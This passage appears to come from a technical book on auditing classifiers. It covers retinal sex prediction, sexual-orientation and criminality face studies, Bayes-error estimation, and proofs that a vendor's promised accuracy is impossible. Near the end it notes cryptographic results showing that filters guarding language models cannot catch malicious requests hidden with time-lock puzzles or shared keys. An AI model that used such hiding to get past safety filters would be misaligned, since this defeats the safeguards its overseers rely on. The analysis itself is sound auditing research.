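In a similar case, Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a neural network could recognize a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUROC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that the finding had captivated many ophthalmologists but nobody had yet replicated it.

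Others soon found the same signal, though it was usually weaker. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a health study that had also supplied some of Poplin's data. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.93. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, its accuracy was 86.5% on UK Biobank photographs but 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The results on the outside photographs still imply a TV of at least 0.56. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) used 135,667 photographs from a more varied group of patients and reached an AUROC of 0.80.

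Researchers can explain part of this signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes differences between men and women in the paths of blood vessels, the color of the retina, and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The disc is more oval in women on average. A simple statistical model using such measurements reached an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults. The neural networks' higher scores may come from other anatomical differences, quirks of the photographs, or both.

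An auditor therefore can't show that an input lacks a signal by asking experts whether they can see one. Doctors have little reason to practice guessing a patient's race or sex from a scan, because both are normally in the record. They may never have learned to notice differences that a network finds after training on thousands of labeled examples.

### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study of 35,326 photographs from a US dating website. All the users were white. The researchers labeled each user gay or straight according to whether they were looking for men or women, and excluded bisexual users. A neural network built to recognize individuals turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model predicted the label from those numbers.

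Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs of people from many countries and ethnic groups, taken from other dating sites. The table gives the AUROCs from both studies, using one photograph per person except for the original facial landmark scores, which used five.

| Input | Men, original study | Women, original study | Men, Leuner | Women, Leuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
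| Photograph of the face | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of facial landmarks, such as eye corners | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Photograph blurred into 25 colored squares | – | – | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Photograph of the face, judged by people | 0.61 | 0.54 | – | – |

Both studies found a real signal but differed on where it was strongest. The original classifier did better on men, and Leuner's on women. The outline of the face was at least as informative as any other feature in the original study, but among the least informative in Leuner's. If both classifiers had relied on the same anatomical feature, their results should have been more alike, although the two populations also differed.

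Wang and Kosinski thought anatomy played a part. They reported that gay men's faces were slightly more feminine on average and lesbians' slightly more masculine, which they linked to a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a simpler explanation, suggesting that the classifier had picked up differences in how people groom and photograph themselves.

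A survey of 8,000 Americans found that straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians, and that gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Given a lesbian and a straight woman, a rule based on eyeshadow alone identified the lesbian 63% of the time. Using seven yes-or-no questions, on topics such as makeup, hair length and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, close to the classifier's 71% with a photograph. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

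The survey shows that grooming and lifestyle could explain the classifier's score for women. It doesn't prove that they do, because the respondents described themselves, while the classifier was given photographs of other people. The essay also gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the classifier's score was higher, at 81%.

The critics also suggested camera angle as an explanation. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they suspected that straight men tend to hold the camera lower. Leuner tested this and found little support for it. The correlation between orientation and the upward or downward tilt of the head was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. If tilt follows a bell curve, tilt alone would give AUROCs of only about 0.56 and 0.52, well below the scores for facial landmarks. However, Leuner had already discarded photographs with a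 strong tilt, and smiling also moves the landmarks.

Beards and glasses alone explain little of the classifiers' scores either. When Leuner made them equally common among gay and straight men, the scores hardly changed. The three critics also took two photographs each of themselves, changing the camera angle and their glasses, facial hair or makeup. Each of Leuner's three classifiers gave both photographs of a person the same label. This is weak evidence that the classifiers rely on anatomy, because the test involved only three people, and the lighting, background and clothing color were similar in both photographs.

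The blurred photographs are the best evidence that much of the signal is superficial. Their twenty-five colored squares contain almost nothing about the shape of a nose or jaw, yet they were as informative as the facial landmarks. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked each photograph until only a thin border of background remained, and the border alone predicted orientation better than chance. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures, and three numbers giving the average brightness of red, green and blue also predicted orientation better than chance.

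In Leuner's collection, the source website was also correlated with sexual orientation. All the photographs of straight users came from one general dating site, but about 90% of the downloaded photographs of gay men, and 93% of those of gay women, came from sites that served only gay men or only gay women. If the final selection kept these proportions, a classifier that identified only the website would have an AUROC of at least 0.95. The actual scores were much lower, so the classifiers can't have identified the sites reliably, but traces of each site's image processing may have helped them.

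In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang defend the role of facial features. They point out that their classifier also worked on Facebook pictures, that it was built on a network trained to focus on fixed features, and that the outline of the face was informative on its own. They add that human judges did no better on the dating photographs than earlier judges had on standardized laboratory pictures, so the dating photographs were not especially revealing, "at least, not to humans".

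The qualification matters because their own study showed that software finds cues that people miss. The judges' poor results therefore don't rule out extra cues in the dating photographs that the software could use. The Facebook test doesn't rule them out either, since people choose their Facebook pictures too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a study in which people identified gay men from Facebook pictures with 58% accuracy when the men had posted the pictures themselves, but only 52% when friends had.

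The size of the original effect is also in some doubt. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis, which he had not checked, that found AUROCs below 0.57 after shuffling the order of Wang and Kosinski's posted data. The posted data also differ from the original because the researchers removed some variables and added a little noise to protect users, though they expected this to make minimal difference.

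Kosinski and Wang's strongest reply is that the cause of the classifier's accuracy makes little difference to privacy. They imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.91, which theirs reached with five photographs per man. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay, compared with seven in a random 100. A hostile government could misuse such a list whether the classifier relied on jaws or eyeglasses. But these results apply to people who say on a dating site whom they want to meet and choose their pictures accordingly. The same classifier might be much less accurate on passport photographs of people who keep their orientation private.

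### Criminality in portraits

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, which includes their original paper, Wu and Zhang (2016) claimed that software could tell convicted criminals from other people by their faces. They used 1,856 portraits of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or scars, and labeled 730 of the men criminals. Their best classifier, a neural network, was right 89.5% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.954.

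The portraits of criminals and non-criminals came from entirely separate sources. Police had published or supplied all the pictures of criminals, which were ordinary government identity photographs, not mugshots. Wu and Zhang had collected the others from the internet, mostly from the websites of organizations such as law firms and real estate companies. People have more reason to look friendly in a photograph for a company website than in one for an identity card.

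The facial differences that Wu and Zhang reported may have arisen because the non-criminals were smiling slightly. In the criminals' portraits the upper lip was more curved, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was smaller. A slight smile flattens the upper lip and widens the mouth. Wu and Zhang replied that they had excluded obvious smiles and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile in the typical non-criminal faces. But those viewers found these faces "somewhat more relaxed", and Wu and Zhang acknowledged that they had not controlled for such faint expressions.

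To test their result, Wu and Zhang relabeled the portraits at random, and the classifiers' average accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the classifiers had not merely memorized a small sample, but it is not evidence against a confound, because random labels also break the link between the label and the source of the picture. The researchers then added visible noise to the portraits to hide any traces of particular cameras. The network's accuracy fell to 76.9%, but this kind of noise can't hide a facial expression.

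They also cropped the pictures to remove clothing, so white collars could no longer reveal which men were office workers. But they could not control for the men's social and economic status, and they expected doing so to lower the scores.

Hashemi and Hall reported an even higher accuracy, 97%, in 2020. Bowyer, King and colleagues examined their data in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020). The 5,000 "criminal" pictures came from a NIST collection of mugshots and the 5,000 "non-criminal" ones from five other collections. The mugshots were all printed photographs digitized with the same model of camera, while the other pictures were taken directly of live people. The file formats also differed, and only the non-criminal pictures were originally in color. A network could have used any of these differences to get a nearly perfect score. Hashemi and Hall had agreed to retract their paper,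 one of them told Bowyer and colleagues.

Bowyer and colleagues then showed how easily this can happen. They took 1,721 pictures from the NIST mugshots and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of ordinary photographs, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of them. It sorted the rest with 95.9% accuracy. When they gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, FERET, it labeled 63% of the portraits criminal, although they expected almost none of the subjects to be convicted criminals.

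After only the first test, a researcher could have claimed to detect criminality with 96% accuracy. That result does show that the total variation distance between the two sets of pictures is at least about 0.92. But the difference is between the collections, so it is useless to a police force that photographs everyone in the same way. Unlike this classifier, the X-ray classifiers kept most of their accuracy when tested on other collections, which came from other hospitals.

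High accuracy alone therefore does not prove that a classifier has found the signal its maker claims. An auditor first needs to know how each group's pictures were collected. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper in which the labels coincide completely with the image sources. They suggest that a more convincing study of criminality would compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record.

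### What the labels record

Even with perfectly matched photographs, the label "criminal" would be a problem. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five pictures of one person: before ever thinking of committing a crime, while planning one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. If the correct label changes between two of the pictures, the classifier can work only if the face changes at the same moment. If every picture is labeled "criminal", the face must have revealed the crime before the person thought of it.

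Whether an act is a crime also depends on where and when it happens. Marijuana use is legal in some US states and a crime in others, and states criminalized marital rape at different times between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. Two people with the same face and the same conduct can therefore need different labels. Mugshots are even weaker evidence of criminality, because American police take them at arrest, before any court has decided guilt. Wu and Zhang mostly used convictions, and later called it "a serious oversight" to have treated them as the truth.

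Bowyer and colleagues conclude that no general criminality detector can exist. Their argument is convincing about criminality as an inner trait, but it doesn't show that faces contain no information about criminal records. Most convicted people are men, so a classifier that recognized only sex would do better than chance in a mixed population. Courts may also convict people with certain faces more readily, which would create a correlation between faces and records. Bowyer and colleagues mention a study that used photographs from a single source and found that people could guess convictions slightly better than chance. Its author warned against using the result in criminal justice.

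Race raises a similar question, though the evidence of a signal is much stronger. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and note that people vary more genetically within races than between them. An X-ray can contain physical or technical features that go with this social category in a particular society, but not the category itself. The researchers had to exclude Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them in different ways, and in one large collection the race of 28% of patients was unknown.

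The networks therefore predict how patients in some American hospitals answered a question about race. In a country with other categories, the same X-ray might need a different label, and a network trained in the United States would need retraining. Self-reported race is still sensible to measure when the concern is discrimination. Gichoya and colleagues point out that biased decisions depend on how people see a patient, not on genetic ancestry, which doctors rarely know.

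## Estimating the lowest achievable error from data

Poor results from existing classifiers don't prove that the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, is high, but one good result is enough to show that it is low. For example, radiologists couldn't see race in X-rays, but a neural network could detect it, which proved that the signal was there.

### What one classifier's error rate proves

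The error rate of any classifier is an upper bound on the Bayes error. If a classifier gets 30 of 1,000 cases wrong, the Bayes error is very probably below 4.3%, allowing for chance. This is true for any population and any kind of classifier, as long as the 1,000 cases are a random sample of the population and nobody used them to build the classifier.

If a classifier gets half of the cases wrong, the Bayes error could still be anywhere from zero to 50%. For example, Schwarz's first probes did badly on matched pairs of requests, but classifiers trained on such pairs separated them well.

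To show that no classifier using the same inputs can achieve the error rate a vendor promises, an auditor needs a lower bound on the Bayes error. Overestimating this bound is more dangerous than underestimating it, because an overestimate can lead the auditor to reject products that might work, while an underestimate only weakens the auditor's case.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar example. *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) showed that with enough examples, the classifier's error rate is at most twice the Bayes error.

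Davenport and Romberg (2017) give a short derivation in their lecture notes. Let η be the probability that a case with input x is a target. The best possible classifier errs on such cases with probability min(η, 1 − η). If the sample is very large, the nearest stored example is almost identical to the new case, so it is a target with almost the same probability η. The nearest-neighbour classifier errs when the two labels differ, which has probability 2η(1 − η). With R\* for the Bayes error and R for the nearest-neighbour error rate, averaging over all inputs gives

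R\* ≤ R ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*).

Solving the second inequality for R\* gives the floor:

**R\* ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − 2R)).**

In the earlier table of messages about household gases, the nearest example to a message is a previous one with the same request. A classifier that copies the label of one such example, chosen at random, errs 32.1% of the time. For that error rate, the formula gives a lower bound of 20.1% on the Bayes error. The true Bayes error is 25%, which lies between the two numbers.

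A classifier can also take a majority vote among the k nearest examples. With two classes and k of at least 3, dividing its error rate by 1 + 1/√k gives a lower bound on the lowest achievable error. Using nine neighbours in the example lowers the upper bound, which is the error rate itself, to 25.2%, but the lower bound is only 18.9%. *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives a sharper formula that raises the lower bound to 20.2%. Using more neighbours therefore brings the upper bound very close to the lowest achievable error but does little to improve the lower bound.

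Cover and Hart's proof placed some conditions on the population, and Devroye (1981) removed them in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*. But the inequality still describes only the limit as the number of examples grows. In a small sample, the nearest example may be quite different from the new case. Suppose the Bayes error is zero but the examples are so sparse that the nearest-neighbour classifier errs 32% of the time. The formula would return a floor of 20%, and an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that a perfect classifier is impossible.

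Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested how large a sample is needed to estimate the Bayes error. They ran 2,500 simulations of each of four artificial two-class problems whose Bayes error they could calculate. Nearest-neighbour estimates were the most accurate overall, but keeping 95% of the estimation errors within a range of five percentage points required at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 with only four features.

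Essays and photographs have far more than four features. Researchers usually reduce the number before estimating the Bayes error, for example by having a neural network turn each image into a short list of numbers. This processing can raise the Bayes error, so a lower bound estimated from the list may not hold for the original photograph.

### Repeated identical inputs

If the same input occurs many times in a sample, an auditor can count its labels directly. The best choice for each input is the majority label, which is wrong for the minority. Adding up the minorities for all inputs and dividing by the sample size n gives

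estimated floor = (1/n) Σ min{targets with input x, non-targets with input x}.

If 100 senders type the same question and 20 of them are malicious, that question contributes 20 unavoidable errors.

This estimate tends to be too low, because chance makes small groups look more uniform than they are. If half the senders of a message are malicious, two copies of it have the same label half the time, in which case they contribute no errors. The table shows the average estimate for two kinds of message.

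| Copies of the message in the sample | 20% of senders malicious | 50% of senders malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 10 | 19.9% | 37.7% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 46.0% |

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, calculated how quickly the shortfall disappears. For an input with m independent labels, it is at most

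η(1 − η) / (m |2η − 1|),

so ten times as many labels make this limit ten times smaller. When η is exactly one half, the formula breaks down and the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, which is why the last column of the table rises so slowly.

An estimate that errs on the low side is safe for an auditor. If the sample is random and the labels are correct, the estimate never exceeds the Bayes error on average, whatever the population. Wrong labels can push it too high. If annotators mistakenly mark one in 20 identical greetings as malicious, the greetings appear to have an error floor of 5% even if every sender was benign.

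The inputs must also be identical. Two photographs that differ in a few pixels are different inputs, and a classifier might use the difference. The method therefore suits short chatbot requests, questionnaires and the pupils' answers to (−2)². Long essays almost never repeat, so the method gives them a floor of zero, which is correct but provides no information.

### Averaging soft labels

A soft label is a probability that a case belongs to a class, given in place of a yes or no. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, showed that someone who has correct soft labels doesn't need a classifier to estimate the Bayes error. If c is the probability that a case is a target, the best classifier errs on such cases with probability min(c, 1 − c). The estimate is the average over all n cases:

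**estimated Bayes error = (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ).**

For four cases with soft labels of 0.95, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the smaller class probabilities are 0.05, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, so the estimate is their mean, 23.75%.

With correct soft labels, this estimate is right on average. For 10,000 cases, it is within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error at least 95% of the time, however complicated the inputs are. It doesn't require the inputs, so a hospital could send an auditor its doctors' probabilities without sharing patients' records.

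Ishida and colleagues also derived a version for people who have soft labels only for real targets. It requires the base rate π:

estimated Bayes error = π × (1 − average of max(0, 2 − 1/c)).

In the table of messages, 60% of malicious senders ask for step-by-step instructions. For that message c is 6/7, so its term in the average is 5/6. The other two messages contribute zero, so the average is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. With π = 1/2, the formula gives the correct 25%.

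Correct probabilities are hard to obtain. A trained neural network can estimate them, but networks tend to be overconfident. When Ishida and colleagues put a network's probabilities into the formula, the result was too low in three of four simulated populations.

Soft labels can also come from a group of people. If 40 of 50 judges call a picture a cat, its soft label for "cat" is 0.8. As with repeated inputs, a small number of votes makes the estimate of the lowest achievable error too low on average, even if the votes follow the true probabilities. For 10,000 images with about 50 votes each, Ishida and colleagues could guarantee only that this bias was at most 55.7 percentage points. Ushio and colleagues reduced that limit to less than 0.3 points, so the number of votes is now a much smaller concern than whether the votes follow the true probabilities.

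### What human judges can and can't see

CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Ishida and colleagues took about 50 human votes per picture from a companion collection, CIFAR-10H, and used them to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest achievable error rate, for four ways of dividing the ten kinds of object into two classes. In all four, a model called the Vision Transformer had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum. It got only 0.05% of the pictures wrong when distinguishing animals from vehicles.

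The researchers first suspected that the model had done well because some test pictures duplicated training pictures. They replaced the duplicates and also tested the model on a new set of pictures. Its error rate rose but stayed below the estimate.

The pictures in CIFAR-10 came from internet searches for words such as "frog" and were then shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so most of the information in the labels came from the original search. The CIFAR-10H judges saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten classes. Some of them were unsure about pictures that the model classified correctly, and the formula counted the doubt in their votes as unavoidable error.

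Ishida and colleagues then scored the model against labels drawn at random from the judges' votes, and its error rate now matched or slightly exceeded the estimate. Under this scoring, if 80% of judges call a picture a frog, a model that correctly answers "frog" is marked wrong 20% of the time. The estimate was a reasonable floor on the error in predicting a random judge's answer, but not on the error in recognizing the object.

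The X-rays show how far the estimate can be from the true minimum error. Suppose an auditor had collected scans from equal numbers of Black and other patients and asked radiologists to guess each patient's race. If the radiologists could see no difference and guessed at random, the soft labels would all be close to 0.5 and the estimated minimum error would be close to 50%. The networks' AUROC of 0.98 implies that the true minimum is at most 10%. Asking more radiologists would only move the estimate closer to 50%.

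Human votes can also make the estimate too low. Suppose every judge correctly believes that a request has a 70% chance of being malicious. If they must answer yes or no, they all vote "malicious". The soft label is then 1 and the estimated error is zero, although the best classifier would misclassify 30% of such requests. The formula works with votes only if the judges split in the same proportions as the true labels, and sensible judges have no reason to split that way. Asking each judge for a probability avoids this problem.

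Judges may also share a mistaken belief. In the earlier example of 10,000 identical requests to find vulnerabilities, 100 came from malicious senders. If all the judges are certain that the request is innocent, the formula returns a minimum error of zero instead of 1%.

### Correcting distorted soft labels

Ushio and colleagues proposed a correction for soft labels that are wrong but in the right order. For example, a cautious doctor might say 40% whenever the true probability is 10%, and 60% whenever it is 90%. The method also needs one true label per case, such as the result of a later biopsy. It has three steps:

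1. Sort the cases from the lowest soft label to the highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with the sequence that comes closest to the true labels without ever decreasing. (This is *isotonic calibration*, and "closest" means the smallest sum of squared differences.)
3. Average min(c, 1 − c) over the new values.

Suppose six sorted cases have the true labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The estimated lowest achievable error is then one sixth, or about 17%. In practice, six cases are far too few. The main part of the bound on the estimate's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

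On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the uncorrected soft labels gave estimates that were much too high. Isotonic calibration brought them down to plausible levels. A simpler correction, which sorted the Fashion-MNIST cases into 25 groups, still gave an estimate well above the error rate of an actual network.

The correction adjusts the size of the soft labels, but it can't supply information that the judges lacked. Ushio and colleagues describe a judge who says 50% every time for two classes that a classifier could separate perfectly. If the classes are equal in size, this judge is perfectly *calibrated*, which means that among cases given a probability of 50%, half are targets. But the estimated minimum error is 50%, when the true minimum is zero. The same would happen with the radiologists, because their guesses don't put the scans in any useful order.

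If soft labels c are calibrated, the average of min(c, 1 − c) equals the error rate of a classifier that labels an input "target" whenever c is above one half. The corrected estimate is therefore an upper bound on the Bayes error, as any classifier's error rate is. It equals the Bayes error only if the judges used everything in the input that could change the best decision.

Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' average scores to estimate the Bayes error in predicting which papers ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepts. They converted the scores into probabilities of acceptance, using the conference's decisions for calibration, and assumed that the organizers accept each paper with the probability its score indicates. The estimated error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. These figures describe how well the average score predicts a decision. The lowest error achievable from the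 papers and reviews may be smaller, because the organizers may also consider what the reviewers wrote.

### Data with a known minimum

In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) avoided human judges by building artificial data whose Bayes error they could calculate. They started with a many-dimensional bell curve for each class. For two classes of equal size and spread, the Bayes error is Φ(−d/2), where d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. The earlier calculation for 17- and 18-year-olds used the same formula, with d equal to one third.

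They then trained a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that turns points from the bell curves into realistic images through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the images contain exactly the same information as the points and have the same Bayes error. Widening the bell curves makes the classes overlap more, so the researchers could make the images almost any level of difficulty to classify.

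When the lowest achievable error is known, we can measure how far real classifiers fall short of it. On easy versions of two image collections, good networks trained on 60,000 images came close to the minimum, but the gap grew on harder versions. On artificial pictures of clothing, even the best of four networks made substantially more errors than necessary. An auditor who took that network's error rate as the minimum would have overestimated the lowest achievable error.

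Theisen and colleagues also used the Bayes error of the artificial images to estimate the Bayes error of the real images that the artificial ones imitated. The table compares some of these estimates with the lowest error rates that researchers had reported for models by 2021.

| Image collection | Estimated Bayes error | Best model's error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
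| Kuzushiji-MNIST (old Japanese characters) | 0.80% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST by class (letters and digits) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

For six of the 11 datasets in the study, the estimate was higher than the error rate of an existing model. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance or mislabelled images, but the CIFAR-10 estimate was about eight times the model's error. The calculation is exact, so the error must come from the flow's imitation of the data. Theisen and colleagues suspect that the flow had too few CIFAR-10 images to learn from. They acknowledge that there is no obvious way to check how close such an estimate is to the true Bayes error.

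### A benchmark for the estimators

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, found a way to test estimators on real data even though nobody knows the right answer. They replaced a share ρ of the labels with random ones. For C equally likely random labels, this changes the Bayes error from R\* to

R\* + ρ(1 − 1/C − R\*).

For example, if the Bayes error of a two-class problem is 10%, randomizing 40% of the labels raises it to 26%. R\* is unknown, but it must lie between zero and the error rate of the best existing model, which gives a narrow range for the correct answer at every noise level. The score penalizes estimates outside that range, with 0 for a perfect result and 1 for random guessing.

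The researchers tested seven estimators on three image collections and three collections of written reviews. Nearest-neighbour methods gave the best floors. A version with several neighbours scored between 0.02 and 0.06 on the images, but 0.25 and 0.29 on two collections of film reviews. It scored 0.00 on the third review collection, from Yelp, but the test was easy to pass there because the best model's error of almost 28% left a wide range. No estimator was best at both floors and ceilings.

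These scores are higher than an auditor should expect, because Renggli and colleagues chose the settings and the way of shortening the inputs that gave each estimator its best result, and an auditor doesn't know those in advance. The nearest-neighbour methods also lost most of their points for overestimating the lowest achievable error, which is the dangerous kind of mistake.

Ushio and colleagues later used the same test to compare ten ways of correcting soft labels on six datasets. Isotonic calibration was among the best three on five datasets, and Platt scaling, an older method that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, was on all six. But the test can't reveal whether the judges missed something, because any estimate between zero and the best model's error passes.

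### No guaranteed rate of convergence

With enough data, one can in principle estimate the Bayes error. *Universal Bayes consistency* (2019) recounts earlier proofs that nearest-neighbour classifiers approach the Bayes error as the amount of data grows, for every population whose inputs are finite lists of numbers. The proofs don't establish how much data is enough, and Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that no general answer exists.

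Their theorem concerns an estimator that receives n randomly chosen cases with their labels. Choose any such estimator and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that shrinks to zero, as slowly as you like. There is then a population for which

**expected error of the estimate ≥ aₙ**

for infinitely many sample sizes n. This is true even if there are only two classes and each input is a single whole number.

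A hypothetical example shows why the lowest achievable error, or Bayes error, is hard to estimate. Suppose people send a billion different messages, all equally common. In one population, each message comes only from malicious senders or only from benign ones, with no pattern to which is which. The Bayes error is zero, because a complete labeled list of the messages would classify every sender correctly. In a second population, each message is equally likely to come from a malicious or a benign sender, so the Bayes error is 50%.

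An auditor who samples 1,000 messages has only about a 0.05% chance of seeing any message twice. Without a repeat, the labels look like 1,000 coin tosses in both populations, so the auditor can't tell whether the lowest achievable error is 0%, as in the first, or 50%, as in the second. An estimate of 25% is 25 points off in both, and any other estimate is further off in at least one of them. A much larger sample would contain repeats and reveal the difference, but in a population with more distinct messages, even that sample might contain no repeats.

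The theorem means that an auditor cannot justify a statement such as "the Bayes error is 20%, plus or minus 2 points" from data alone, however large the sample. The auditor must also make an assumption about the population. A common one is that similar inputs have similar probabilities, which rules out the first population in the example. *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) reports the same difficulty when the task is to predict a number instead of a class, and analyses two estimators under an assumption of this kind.

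Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the case. Apparent age probably changes little when a face changes slightly. But two texts similar in style can contain very different numbers of green tokens if one is watermarked, and an estimator that compares style would miss this.

The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee for soft labels, because correct soft labels contain information that ordinary labels lack. It also allows one-sided bounds on the lowest achievable error without any assumption about the population's shape. A classifier's error on fresh cases still gives a valid upper bound, and conflicting labels on identical inputs still give a valid lower bound, once each is adjusted for chance. But nobody can guarantee how much data it takes to bring the two bounds close together. In the example with a billion messages, 1,000 cases would almost always leave the lower bound at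 zero and the upper bound near 50%.

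## How an auditor can establish that a claim is impossible

An auditor can show that a vendor's promise is impossible by proving that the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve with the same input, is higher than the promise allows. The proof doesn't require the exact Bayes error. It is harder than showing that one product fails a test, because it has to cover every classifier that could be built for that input.

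### Fixing the claim

The claim "Our filter is 95% accurate at stopping malicious requests" is too vague to prove or refute. The auditor first has to specify the population, the exact input, the definition of the label and the promised error rates. A usable version might be "Among requests sent to this chatbot in March, our filter, which reads only the text, flags at least 95% of those whose senders meant to harm someone and at most 5% of the rest."

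The population matters because the same tool can be applied to very different cases in different places. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for deciding whom to detain before trial in the United States. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the tool.

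To establish exactly what input the classifier receives, the auditor needs an outline of the system's parts and how they connect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, calls this outline the model skeleton and says it shows what kinds of data the system expects. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, because an impossibility proof applies to any model with the same input.

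The definition of the label has to specify how to classify awkward cases, such as a curious teenager who asks how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The error rates have to include cases that the classifier leaves undecided. Otherwise a filter could return "unsure" for every ambiguous request, classify the rest correctly, and seem perfect.

### Four routes to a proof

The most direct way to establish impossibility is to find collisions, which are cases with identical inputs but opposite labels. This requires a record of exactly what the classifier received and reliable labels for both cases. A promise of 95% and 5% allows some errors, so the auditor also has to show that collisions are common enough to cause more errors than that. Two colleagues could stage a collision by typing the same question for different reasons, but this would not show how often collisions happen in real use. The argument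 also fails if the inputs differ in some detail that the auditor overlooked, such as the age of the account.

An auditor can also show that the classifier's whole input is derived from a source that contains no information about the label. By the data processing inequality, the input then contains none either. The safest evidence that a source lacks this information is that the label was assigned at random. Suppose a developer randomly picks 500,000 documents from a set of one million and trains a language model on them. A document's text then contains no information about whether the developer picked it, so a classifier that receives only the text, or a summary of it, can't do better than guessing. A classifier that can also query the trained model might succeed, because it has another source of information.

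Without random selection, this argument depends on a belief about what the source contains. That belief can be wrong, as the radiologists' belief about race in X-rays was. The argument also fails if later handling of the data adds a signal, for example because staff save the two groups' files in different formats.

To bound the overlap of the two distributions, an auditor needs random samples of both classes and a method that may underestimate the overlap but never overestimates it. Counting the labels of identical inputs meets this requirement, but most estimators of the Bayes error do not.

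Finally, the auditor can accept that the signal is present and prove that no feasible computation can find it. The auditor must show that any successful classifier could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, and must state that assumption and the computing power it allows. Ball and colleagues do this with time-lock puzzles for filters much faster than the model they protect. They also prove a version for language models that share a secret key with malicious senders. This version rules out even filters slower than the model, as long as they cannot break cryptography, and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Such a proof fails if its assumption is false, and it applies to a real product only if senders hide their requests in this way.

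### A worked audit

Suppose a vendor promises that its text-only filter catches 95% of malicious requests and flags 5% of benign ones. This requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.90 between the texts of the two classes. An auditor then finds that 30% of the requests in each class consist of the same texts in the same proportions. TV is therefore at most 0.70, so a text-only filter that flags 5% of benign requests can catch at most 75% of malicious ones.

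The same result follows from considering a perfect filter. In the best case for the vendor, the other 70% of malicious requests look nothing like benign ones, and the filter flags them all. To catch more, it has to flag some of the shared texts, and for each additional percentage point of malicious requests it catches, it also flags a percentage point of benign ones. If it can flag at most 5% of benign requests, it catches at most 75% of malicious ones. To reach the promised 95%, it would have to flag 25% of benign requests.

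In practice, the auditor has only samples. To estimate the overlap, the auditor takes the smaller of each text's shares in the two samples and adds up these numbers. This estimate tends to be slightly too low, which favours the vendor, because chance makes two samples look less alike than the populations they come from. With n requests in each sample, one can be 95% confident that

true overlap ≥ observed overlap − √(ln 20 / n).

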